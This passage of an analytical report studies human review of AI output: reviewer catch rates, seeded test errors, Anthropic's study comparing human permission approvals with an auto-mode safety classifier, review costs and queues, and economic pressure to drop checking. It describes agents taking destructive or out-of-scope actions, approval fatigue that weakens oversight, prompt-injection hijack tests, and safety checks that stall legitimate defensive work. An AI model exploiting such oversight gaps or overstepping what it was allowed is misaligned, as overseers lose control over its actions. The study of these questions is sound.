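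A higher threshold can be rational. Suppose the reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.64 wants to make as few mistakes as possible and counts a missed error and a false override as equally bad. Her best threshold would catch 79 percent of errors if half of the AI's decisions were wrong, 16 percent if 5 percent were wrong, and 2 percent if 1 percent were wrong. At low error rates, nearly every objection she could raise would be mistaken. In the example, she catches 40 percent at an error rate of 5 percent, so she behaves as though a missed error were about three times as bad as a false override. If an organisation thinks a missed error is 20 times as bad, it has to tell her so and accept many more false overrides.

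When targets are rare, people also look at fewer objects before giving up. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that people's minds wander more often when there is seldom anything to find. Some misses are accidental responses. Madhavan (2013) describes research in which people had noticed the target but answered "no" too quickly because they were so used to giving that answer. A button that undoes the last approval would help reviewers correct such mistakes.

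Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks where people search pictures, which differ from reading a benefits decision or a page of code. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts missed targets with an opposite effect, in which people widen their idea of what counts as a target once clear examples become scarce. This widening seems more likely when the standard is vague, as with "misleading" or "inappropriate" text, than when an income figure is either right or wrong.

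A reviewer's catch rate is likely to fall as the AI improves. Suppose the AI's errors drop from 50 to 10 per 1,000 decisions and the reviewer's catch rate drops from 40 to 20 percent. The public is much better off, because uncaught errors fall from 30 to 8. But the reviewer now reads about as much as before to catch 2 errors instead of 20.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a mistake that an organisation places among real cases to test whether the reviewer notices it. Since the organisation knows where the seeded errors are, it can calculate the share the reviewer catches without rechecking hundreds of approvals.

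Many airports use threat image projection to measure how many threats their screeners catch. While a screener inspects X-rays of passengers' bags, the system adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to some of them. If the screener reports one, the system reveals that it was fictitious. At many airports subject to EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum catch rate must retrain and pass a test before they screen again.

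In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 X-ray images containing projected threats. Screeners there caught 88 percent of the projected threats in their daily work, but the raters found 34 percent of the images unrealistic. For example, a bomb might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. They judged 65 percent of the images unrealistic when the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent when it was inside a bag.

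Unrealistic threats are generally easier to spot, so Riz à Porta and colleagues think the 88 percent probably overstates how many real threats the screeners would catch. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on projected threats also do well on a certification test. Nobody knows how large the overstatement is, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites real-world miss rates as high as 95 percent for baggage screeners.

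The best source of realistic seeded errors is the AI's own past mistakes, which an organisation can collect from appeals, complaints and audits. The 52 dangerous actions in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, for example, came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Such a collection leaves out the mistakes nobody noticed, which may be the most important ones. If there are too few real errors, someone can change one detail in a correct case and check that the rest of the file still fits. A colleague who knows the work should then try to pick the seeded cases out of a pile of real ones, because if the colleague can spot them, the reviewers can too.

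The mix of seeded errors matters as much as their realism. The workers in the emissions experiment caught 82 percent of typing errors but 31 percent of accounting errors. They would have scored 77 percent on a set with nine typing errors for every accounting error, and 36 percent with the proportions reversed. An organisation should report the catch rate for each kind of error, and if it wants one overall figure, weight the kinds by how often the AI makes them. It should also seed some unusual but correct cases, because reviewers are most likely to change these wrongly.

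An error planted to test a reviewer must never take effect. Putting it in an invented claimant's file is safer than putting it in a real person's, and someone has to withdraw the test case before a letter goes out, whatever the reviewer decides.

Seeding makes errors more common, so it can weaken the prevalence effect it is supposed to measure. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested students who searched for a T among 12 shapes, with a T present in one display out of ten. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays when the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T among 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback after each extra display. False alarms did not noticeably increase.

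In another experiment, the students looked for a T or an O. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. In a third experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the frequently seeded letter, which may explain the improvement. They did not inspect more shapes overall. A fourth experiment indicated that the benefit came from targets seeming more common, and that feedback alone did not produce it.

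Seeding may help reviewers as well as test them, but only with the kinds of error that an organisation seeds. The score also describes only reviewers who have seeds in their queue. Evidence from more practical settings is mixed. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that newly trained airport screeners did better during a set of bags with many banned objects, and kept some of the improvement when the objects became rare again. Wolfe's team tried seven remedies in the laboratory, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases were no better than having two people check each image in a simulated breast-screening task.

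**How many are needed.** If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 seeded errors, the best estimate of her catch rate is 50 percent, but a true rate anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent is compatible with the result (this is a 95 percent confidence interval). Two equally good reviewers could easily catch 7 and 13. For a margin of error m on either side of a catch rate p, the number of seeded errors required is roughly:

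number = 3.84 × p × (1 − p) / m²

Estimating a catch rate near 50 percent with 95 percent confidence takes 96 seeded errors for a margin of 10 points and 384 for a margin of 5. If an office seeds one case in every 100 and a reviewer handles 40 cases a day, that reviewer will take 240 working days to see 96 seeded errors. Most organisations will therefore learn much about their reviewers as a group but very little about any one of them. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the group's rate from 50 to 40 percent, an office would need nearly 400 seeded errors before the fall and as many after it.

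Secretly testing staff on fake cases is a form of surveillance, and reviewers who discover it may reasonably resent it. Telling them that seeded cases exist, without saying which ones, makes the test somewhat less realistic but seems worth it. Punishing individuals for low scores is a worse idea, partly because a score out of 20 is mostly luck. Punishment also gives reviewers a reason to warn each other about seeded cases, object to anything odd, or look for signs of a fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners could search for flaws in the projected images instead of searching for weapons.

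Managers can also cheat by seeding easy errors and announcing a high catch rate, or, if they want to replace the reviewers, by seeding hard errors and announcing a low one. It helps if someone with no stake in the result chooses the errors.

### Anthropic's permission-prompt study

Anthropic used seeded errors to compare human review with automated review. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most of its subscription plans. In this mode, a separate AI classifier checks actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

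For the comparison, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, a catch rate of 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 percent. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it would have allowed. These figures imply that both would have missed 110 commands. A tester working behind the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, a very small gain for the effort of answering every prompt.

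Testers also got worse as the prompts went on. They refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct measurement so far of approval fatigue, but the cause may be the prevalence effect again rather than tiredness, because someone who has seen 50 harmless requests has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. A break would not change that expectation, though it would relieve tiredness. Some of the drop may also come from differences between testers, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared.

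Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to understand than a single command, and people have opinions about it. But the rejection rate doesn't measure how many errors users catch, since they may reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently.

A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62 percent of users have at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and prompts that did not make the effect clear to 31. Some of these users had faced hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions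 that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. A company that treats repeated approval as growing trust and widens the agent's permissions could be making a serious mistake.

#### How far to trust the result

Anthropic ran the study, and the result supports a product decision it was about to announce. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a destructive command. A developer whose own database is at risk would presumably look harder, so the rate in real use may be higher than 13.6 percent. The average across these testers is precise to within about 2 points either way, but because each person reviewed only one command, the study doesn't measure how much individual testers differ.

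Anthropic also does not report the testers' false override rate, which is how often they refused safe commands. If they did so 3 percent of the time, the rate at which users reject permission requests in general, their sensitivity was about 0.8, half that of the benefits reviewer in the example. Anthropic's earlier article included both rates for an earlier version of the classifier. That version blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, almost all presumably harmless, and missed 17 percent of 52 real dangerous actions. With so few dangerous actions, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it.

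Comparing real sessions avoids the problem of testers who have nothing at stake. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

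But these users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been more experienced or given Claude different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session, and the comparison could mislead if the safety systems flagged the two kinds of session differently. The direction of the difference agrees with the experiment, which makes it more credible, but its size could be quite different in a randomised trial.

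#### Independent evidence

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the experiment, but two independent studies measured both rates for people approving an agent's actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Some saw an ordinary prompt, and others saw one that also stated what the action would do given the agent's earlier steps. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The table shows results for the 34 participants who approved or denied each action. The sensitivities are calculated from the average rates.

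| Study and condition | Bad requests among all requests | Bad requests stopped | Sound requests refused | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt with consequences | 50% | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% | 1.8 |
| Anthropic, coding sessions | one per session | 13.6% | not reported | unknown |

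The fuller prompt made Hossain's volunteers more suspicious, so they refused more sound requests, but they also got better at telling bad requests from sound ones. In Yan's study, the catch rate depended heavily on the action. Only 4 of the 34 participants stopped the assistant from phoning the airport to confirm a flight, while 27 stopped it from posting publicly that the user was travelling. Some of those who allowed the phone call may have wanted it, in which case they did not miss an error.

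People in both studies caught a far larger share of bad requests than Anthropic's testers did. They saw at most 18 prompts, bad requests were common, and reviewing was their only task. Anthropic's testers were busy coding and met a single bad request in a long run of harmless ones. These differences all favour a higher catch rate in the studies, but we can't tell from the studies how much each contributed. The testers' 13.6 percent is therefore a poor estimate of what people can do when they concentrate on reviewing. It may be a fair estimate for people using coding agents, who, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, have to get the work done and oversee the agent at the same time.

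In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees with the main conclusion, that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe, but notes that the classifier still let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode withstood all 720 attempts in an outside test to hijack the agent with planted instructions.

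Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. In its earlier article, the company called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because none of the 1,053 testers were told to review carefully. The catch rate of careful reviewers on high-stakes changes is still unknown.

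## Working out what full review costs in time and money

Under full review, the reviewer's time limits how much the AI can speed up the work, because a faster AI does not make the reviewer read faster. The reviewer's time can also account for nearly all of the cost.

### The speed ceiling

When an AI drafts work and a person reviews it, the gain in speed is:

speed-up = unaided time / (generation time + review time + redo time)

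Even if an AI produced drafts instantly and never made mistakes, the reviewer would still have to read each draft to know that it was right. The speed-up therefore cannot exceed the time the person would take without the AI divided by the time they take to review a draft, and if checking takes as long as writing, the AI saves no time. A caseworker who takes 60 minutes to write an assessment and 15 minutes to check one can become at most four times as fast.

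*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes this ceiling as a case of Amdahl's law, the rule from computer engineering that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits how much faster the whole job can go.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, measured the quantities in the formula. Professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks from their own work, such as producing spreadsheets, reports and slide decks. Other experts in the same occupation then graded the results by comparing unlabeled AI and human versions. On the 220 tasks used for the calculation, a human expert needed 404 minutes on average, and reviewing an AI's version took 109 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, so it needed about 4.5 minutes. The graders preferred its version to the human one 39 percent of the time.

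Suppose an expert asks GPT-5 for one draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft is not good enough. The average time is 4.5 minutes for the draft, plus 109 for the review, plus 61 percent of the 404 minutes the task takes by hand. That comes to about 360 minutes, a speed-up of only 1.12 over working by hand. If the expert instead keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, each attempt takes 113.5 minutes and 39 percent of attempts succeed, so the average is 113.5 / 0.39, or 291 minutes, a speed-up of 1.39. OpenAI said in its announcement of the benchmark, which Lijo quotes, that the best models were roughly 100 times faster than experts.

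The costs follow the same pattern. At median wages, the expert's own work cost $361 per task and a review cost $86, while GPT-5's draft cost less than a dollar. The draft alone gives a 474-fold saving, but once review is included, the saving falls to 1.18-fold with one attempt and 1.63-fold with repeated attempts.

Newer models produce far more drafts that are good enough. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports a GDPval score of 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2, and *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5. The table applies GPT-5's generation and review times to these scores.

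| Model | Drafts good enough | Speed-up, one attempt | Speed-up, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 1.75 | 2.52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 2.32 | 3.02 |
| A perfect model | 100% | 3.56 | 3.56 |

Experts who used GPT-4o this way would have been slower than experts who ignored it. With these times, at least 28 percent of a model's drafts have to be good enough before using it saves time. The later scores count ties with the human expert as well as wins. That seems fair for judging whether a draft is usable, but it exaggerates the improvement since GPT-5.

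GPT-5.5 is already close to the ceiling. A perfect model would be only 18 percent faster, while halving the review time would raise GPT-5.5's speed-up from 3.0 to 5.8. (OpenAI did not list a GDPval score for a later model on its launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.)

The ceiling of 3.6 is a rough figure for one set of tasks. The 109 minutes came from graders who were new to the task and had to compare two versions, so a manager who knows the project might need less time. But finding every error in a report is harder than choosing the better of two. The 404 minutes came from the experts' own estimates, which other experts checked. A separate summary of the same 220 tasks gives an average of 9.5 hours, which would put the ceiling at about 5. Patwardhan and colleagues also note that they left out the time someone would normally spend reviewing the human expert's work. If that took another 109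 minutes, the ceiling would be 4.5.

The calculation probably also underestimates GPT-5's speed-up, because it treats every draft that lost to the human version as useless. When experts rated a set of the losing drafts, only about 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the most common was "acceptable but subpar". If the expert redid only the bad and catastrophic drafts, GPT-5's speed-up with one attempt would be about 2.2. However, the calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad draft (a catch rate of 100 percent) and never rejects a good one (a false override rate of zero). No reviewer in the experiments on approving an agent's actions was guaranteed to be this accurate.

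### Waiting for a reviewer

The ceiling counts only the minutes a reviewer spends on a case, but cases also wait their turn. For one reviewer who takes cases in order, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review:

average turnaround in hours = 1 / (cases the reviewer can handle per hour − cases arriving per hour)

This assumes that cases arrive at random, that review times vary randomly around their average, and that the pattern continues long enough to stabilize.

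A reviewer who can handle 10 cases an hour spends 6 minutes on each. If 8 cases arrive per hour, the average turnaround is 30 minutes, including 24 minutes of waiting. If 9.5 arrive, 19 percent more, the average turnaround is 2 hours, four times as long. At 10 or more arrivals an hour, the backlog keeps growing.

The delay rises so steeply because random arrivals come in clusters. A reviewer with time to spare clears a cluster quickly, but a reviewer who is busy 95 percent of the time is still working on it when the next cluster comes. About 1 in 20 cases take more than three times as long as the average, which at 9.5 arrivals an hour means more than 6 hours for a 6-minute review.

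An organisation that wants a 30-minute turnaround therefore has to pay this reviewer to be idle a fifth of the time, so each case costs 7.5 minutes of wages instead of 6. Sharing a queue also shortens turnaround. Two such reviewers with 19 arrivals an hour between them would have an average turnaround of about an hour, half of what they would have with separate queues. Making every review take the same time would have a similar effect for a single reviewer, but it is hard to do this without cutting short the cases that need the most attention.

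Skimming is the easiest way to shorten the queue. If the reviewer who receives 9.5 cases an hour spends 5 minutes on each instead of 6, the average turnaround drops from 2 hours to 24 minutes. Her manager sees the improvement the same day, but the effect on her catch rate goes unnoticed unless someone measures it.

Real queues can be worse than the formula predicts. AI agents that work overnight may deliver a batch of cases at nine in the morning, and reviewers have meetings and holidays.

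### When any delay is too long

A two-hour wait is tolerable for most benefit claims. In cyber defence, an intruder can use those two hours to copy files and break into more machines, so a correct response may come too late to help. Even a reviewer with an empty queue needs a few minutes to understand an alert. The same problem arises with fraud checks on card payments, where the customer is waiting at the till, and with a car's emergency brakes.

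In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI warns that the model's extra safety checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review a paused action before the model continues, while a task running through the programming interface stops. OpenAI added these checks because the skills that help defenders also help attackers. However, they can slow defenders while an attacker with an unrestricted system faces no such pauses.

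Not everything a security team does is urgent. Disconnecting an infected laptop is urgent and easy to undo, so a person can authorise it in advance and review it afterwards. Wiping a server is harder to undo, and rewriting the firewall rules can often wait until someone has read the proposal.

### Writing code and releasing it

Software companies offer the best evidence of what happens when AI produces more than people can review, because they record each step of their work. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can read and comment on before someone merges it into the main version of the program. Several changes may then go out to users in one release.

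*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code. It compared developers who had adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines changed by 741 percent, pull requests by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent. For all the AI tools together, including those that finish a developer's line or work alone on an assigned task, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent.

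Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which means that plentiful code mostly can't make up for scarce human effort; for that, the elasticity would have to be above 1. By their estimates, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only about 59 percent if human effort stayed the same. This also limits speed, but they fitted the model to early autocomplete tools, and newer agents do better than it predicts because they also help with later stages.

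It is hard to say how much of this bottleneck is review. Most of the gain disappears before a developer opens a pull request. Some of that early loss comes from the developer's own checking, but some is probably wordier code, which adds lines without adding features. The drop from 65 percent more pull requests to 20 percent more releases reflects review by colleagues, but also testing, packaging and the decision about when to release. A team may also put more changes into each release, so the number of releases may understate its progress. Many developers on public projects work alone, so they don't wait for a colleague's review.

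Demirer and colleagues also found bottlenecks unrelated to review. The number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of newly launched apps did not increase. The new apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating review. It examines a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

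The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and his colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI, and the rest to changes that affected everyone at once, which may or may not have involved AI.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share with automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

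To locate the delay, He and colleagues split each pull request into phases and compared those labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the announcement, the AI-written ones took about 3 percent less time to write, but they waited about 15 percent longer for a first human review and took about 20 percent longer from that review to a final decision. They did not go through more rounds of revision, so extra repairs are unlikely to explain the delay.

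This is good evidence that the delay arose during review rather than coding, but it doesn't show that reviewers spent 20 percent more time reading. The last phase also includes time when the author was thinking about a comment or busy with something else. The AI-written changes may have been more complicated in ways their size does not capture.

The queue is easier to see in the slowest cases. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received written human comments took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged changes, it peaked at about 66 hours and then fell, because the company had shortened its queue by routing more changes around it.

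So far, this does not seem to have caused obvious mistakes at the company. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the missing comments would have caught few serious faults, or the automated reviewers caught them instead. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss outages and code that becomes hard to maintain, and maintenance problems could take years to appear.

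### The pressure to stop checking

The company's engineers had a target that rewarded merged changes, so slow review made the target harder to meet. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that markets put similar pressure on every firm that uses AI. In their account, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which do not grow as fast. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

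Their theory sorts work by whether it is cheap to automate and affordable to verify. Work that meets both conditions is safe to automate on a large scale. Early AI products did this kind of work, because a user can judge a picture or a few lines of code in seconds. The danger is work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, which they call the "runaway risk zone", because a firm can gain by using AI without checking its output, even if society loses.

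A simple example shows how that can happen. Suppose a company processes benefit claims with an AI, and its reviewer costs $40 an hour and takes 6 minutes per case. Each review costs $4. If the AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases and the reviewer's catch rate is 40 percent, she catches one error in every 50 cases:

cost per error caught = cost per review / (error rate × catch rate) = $4 / (0.05 × 0.40) = $200

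Now suppose that each missed error costs the claimant $900 and the company $100, since few claimants complain. Review saves $1,000 of harm for every $200 spent, which is a bargain, but the company itself spends $200 to save $100. A competitor that drops the review saves $4 per case and pays an average of $2 more for missed errors, so it can charge $2 less. (The example ignores correct decisions that the reviewer spoils, which would make review look worse.)

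The case for dropping review gets stronger as the AI improves, and dropping it is sometimes right. If the error rate falls to 1 percent and the catch rate to 20 percent, catching one error costs $2,000. Reviewing every case is then a waste, even if the company pays for all the harm. Reviewing some cases may still be worthwhile. The company and the public disagree only when catching an error costs more than the error would cost the company but less than it would cost everyone combined.

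Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of reviewers to shrink too. People learn to judge work by doing it, and firms are giving the junior work to AI. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, reports that research cited in the paper found employment fell about 16 percent among younger workers in occupations exposed to AI. Bainbridge had a similar worry about a second generation of operators who never ran the plant by hand. Senior staff may speed up the decline in reviewers by turning their expertise into training data.

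The argument is a theory, and its premises are more certain than its conclusion. At the software company, people commented on a smaller share of the work as AI output grew, but they were responding to an internal target, not to a cheaper competitor. Automation also became more expensive by some measures. Spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, although AI was also doing much more of the work by then.

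Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made an earlier version of the argument in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that agents would outcompete "tools", which give information and leave every action to a person, and which some people had proposed as a way to make AI safe. An agent acts without waiting for anyone, which gives its owner an economic advantage, and it can also learn better because it chooses what to try and sees the results. An owner who approves each step gives up part of both advantages.

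Branwen's argument is strongest where success depends on speed, as in financial trading. It is weaker for a hospital or an accountancy firm, whose customers pay partly for someone to take responsibility for the work. It also concerns approval before the AI acts, and does not address how much a person should check afterwards.

### Who pays when nobody checks

Average speed and average cost omit rare disasters, which are often the reason for having a reviewer. Patwardhan and colleagues say that their calculation does not include catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated about 3 percent of GPT-5's losing drafts "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis, advice to commit fraud or an insult to a customer. That is nearly 2 percent of all drafts. At $86 per review, a reviewer who caught all of them would cost about $4,700 per catastrophe prevented, and one who caught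 40 percent would cost nearly $12,000. A wrong diagnosis can easily cost more than that, while an insult to a customer usually costs less.

A firm that stops reviewing may also go a long time without learning that stopping was a mistake. After 3,000 unreviewed cases without a disaster, it can be 95 percent confident only that the true disaster rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If each disaster costs $10 million, a rate just below that would mean an expected loss of almost $10,000 per case. Murray reports that Catalini cited the 2010 flash crash, a sudden collapse in share prices, as an example of complex automated systems failing in ways people did not understand at the time.

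Even ordinary mistakes remain when nobody looks for them. Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same AI to write a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in 6 minutes without checking it. The second analyst saves another 28 minutes but leaves two wrong figures for someone else to deal with. Skipping the check was worthwhile only if each error takes less than 14 minutes to find and fix.

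Lijo proposes that studies report this break-even cost along with the time saved:

break-even cost per error = time saved per task / extra errors per task

A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks breaks even if each extra error takes 600 minutes to fix. It is worth using for work where an error takes an hour to fix, but not where it takes two weeks. Michigan's unemployment agency saved its investigators' time by letting a computer issue fraud findings on its own, but claimants lost money to wrong findings until the agency had to re-examine the cases and refund them.

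Making firms pay for the harm would remove much of the pressure to stop checking. In the benefits example, a company liable for the claimant's $900 would keep its reviewer without anyone ordering it to. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules of this kind and expect some firms to sell guarantees of AI output. But liability works only if the injured person discovers the error and can prove who caused it. That was difficult for the Polish job seekers who could not see how the computer had scored them.

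Review can also take less time if reviewers have less to read, even if they can't read faster. A figure with a link to the exact line of the source takes seconds to check, and a program can run thousands of tests on a piece of code before a reviewer opens it. In Lijo's model of a worker who checks as much as the stakes justify, a more accurate AI mainly saves time as long as its work still needs checking. Making the work easier to check also reduces the number of errors that get through.

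Having another AI do the checking is the cheapest option. Catalini and colleagues say it gives false confidence, because two systems with the same blind spots will miss the same errors. That risk is serious, especially when both systems come from the same developer, but human reviewers don't necessarily do better. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. A firm can measure how far the two systems' blind spots overlap by giving both of them errors that people have already confirmed and counting how many both miss.

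## Checking whether a reviewer's corrections improve the results

Review can make a system less accurate as well as slower, because reviewers sometimes change correct decisions. The benefits reviewer in the earlier example corrected 20 of the AI's 50 wrong decisions but made 28 of the 950 correct ones wrong, so accuracy across the 1,000 cases fell from 95.0 percent to 94.2 percent.

### The break-even error rate

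Review raises accuracy only if the reviewer fixes more decisions than she spoils:

error rate × catch rate > (1 − error rate) × false override rate

Solving for the AI's error rate gives the point at which her work makes no difference to accuracy:

break-even error rate = false override rate / (false override rate + catch rate)

For the benefits reviewer, this is 0.0295 / (0.0295 + 0.40), or 6.9 percent. She helps if the AI is wrong more often than that, and does harm if it is wrong less often. The table shows her effect on 1,000 decisions by AI systems of different quality, assuming her two rates stay the same.

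| Wrong AI decisions | Fixed | Spoiled | Accuracy before review | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 24 | 80.0% | 85.6% |
| 100 | 40 | 27 | 90.0% | 91.3% |
| 50 | 20 | 28 | 95.0% | 94.2% |
| 10 | 4 | 29 | 99.0% | 96.5% |

With 200 errors, she adds about 56 correct decisions. If an office buys a better AI and keeps the same reviewer, her corrections can therefore start to make the results worse, even though she works exactly as before.

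Her rates would probably not stay the same, because people object less often when errors are rare. If her sensitivity stayed at 1.64 and she always chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy, she would never reduce accuracy on average, but she would not improve it much either. At 50 errors per 1,000 decisions, she would fix about 8 and spoil about 4. At 10 errors per 1,000, she would add a net gain of about one correct decision in every 10,000. Her actual threshold would suit an AI that was wrong about 15 percent of the time. Someone who learned the job on an older, worse system might well have such a threshold and see no reason to change it.

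The formula assumes that every error the reviewer catches becomes a correct decision. This is true for yes-or-no decisions, but a reviewer who recalculates a payment can replace one wrong amount with another. For payment amounts, the catch rate should include only the errors she corrects.

An office can check whether review is doing harm without measuring the catch rate. A second person can re-examine the 48 decisions the reviewer changed, preferably without knowing which answer came from the AI. If fewer than half of the changes were improvements, review is lowering accuracy. Here, 20 of the 48 were improvements, or 42 percent. With so few changes, the true share could be from about 29 to 56 percent, so the office would need a few hundred changes to be confident.

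### Person, AI, or both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone, and how well people did with the AI's help. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. Because they used different scoring, the paper pooled their results using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size.

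People working with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). In more than 95 percent of the human-AI combinations, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so the finding applies fairly directly to a human in the loop.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Where people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), and where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Part of this difference arises because the combination was compared with people alone in the first case and with the AI alone in the second. People improved more over working alone when the AI was better than they were (g = 0.74), but not enough to match it.

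About 85 percent of the results came from tasks where people chose among fixed options, and these showed an average loss. Tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain that could have been due to chance. Someone who edits an AI's draft may therefore be more likely to improve the result than someone who approves or rejects its verdicts.

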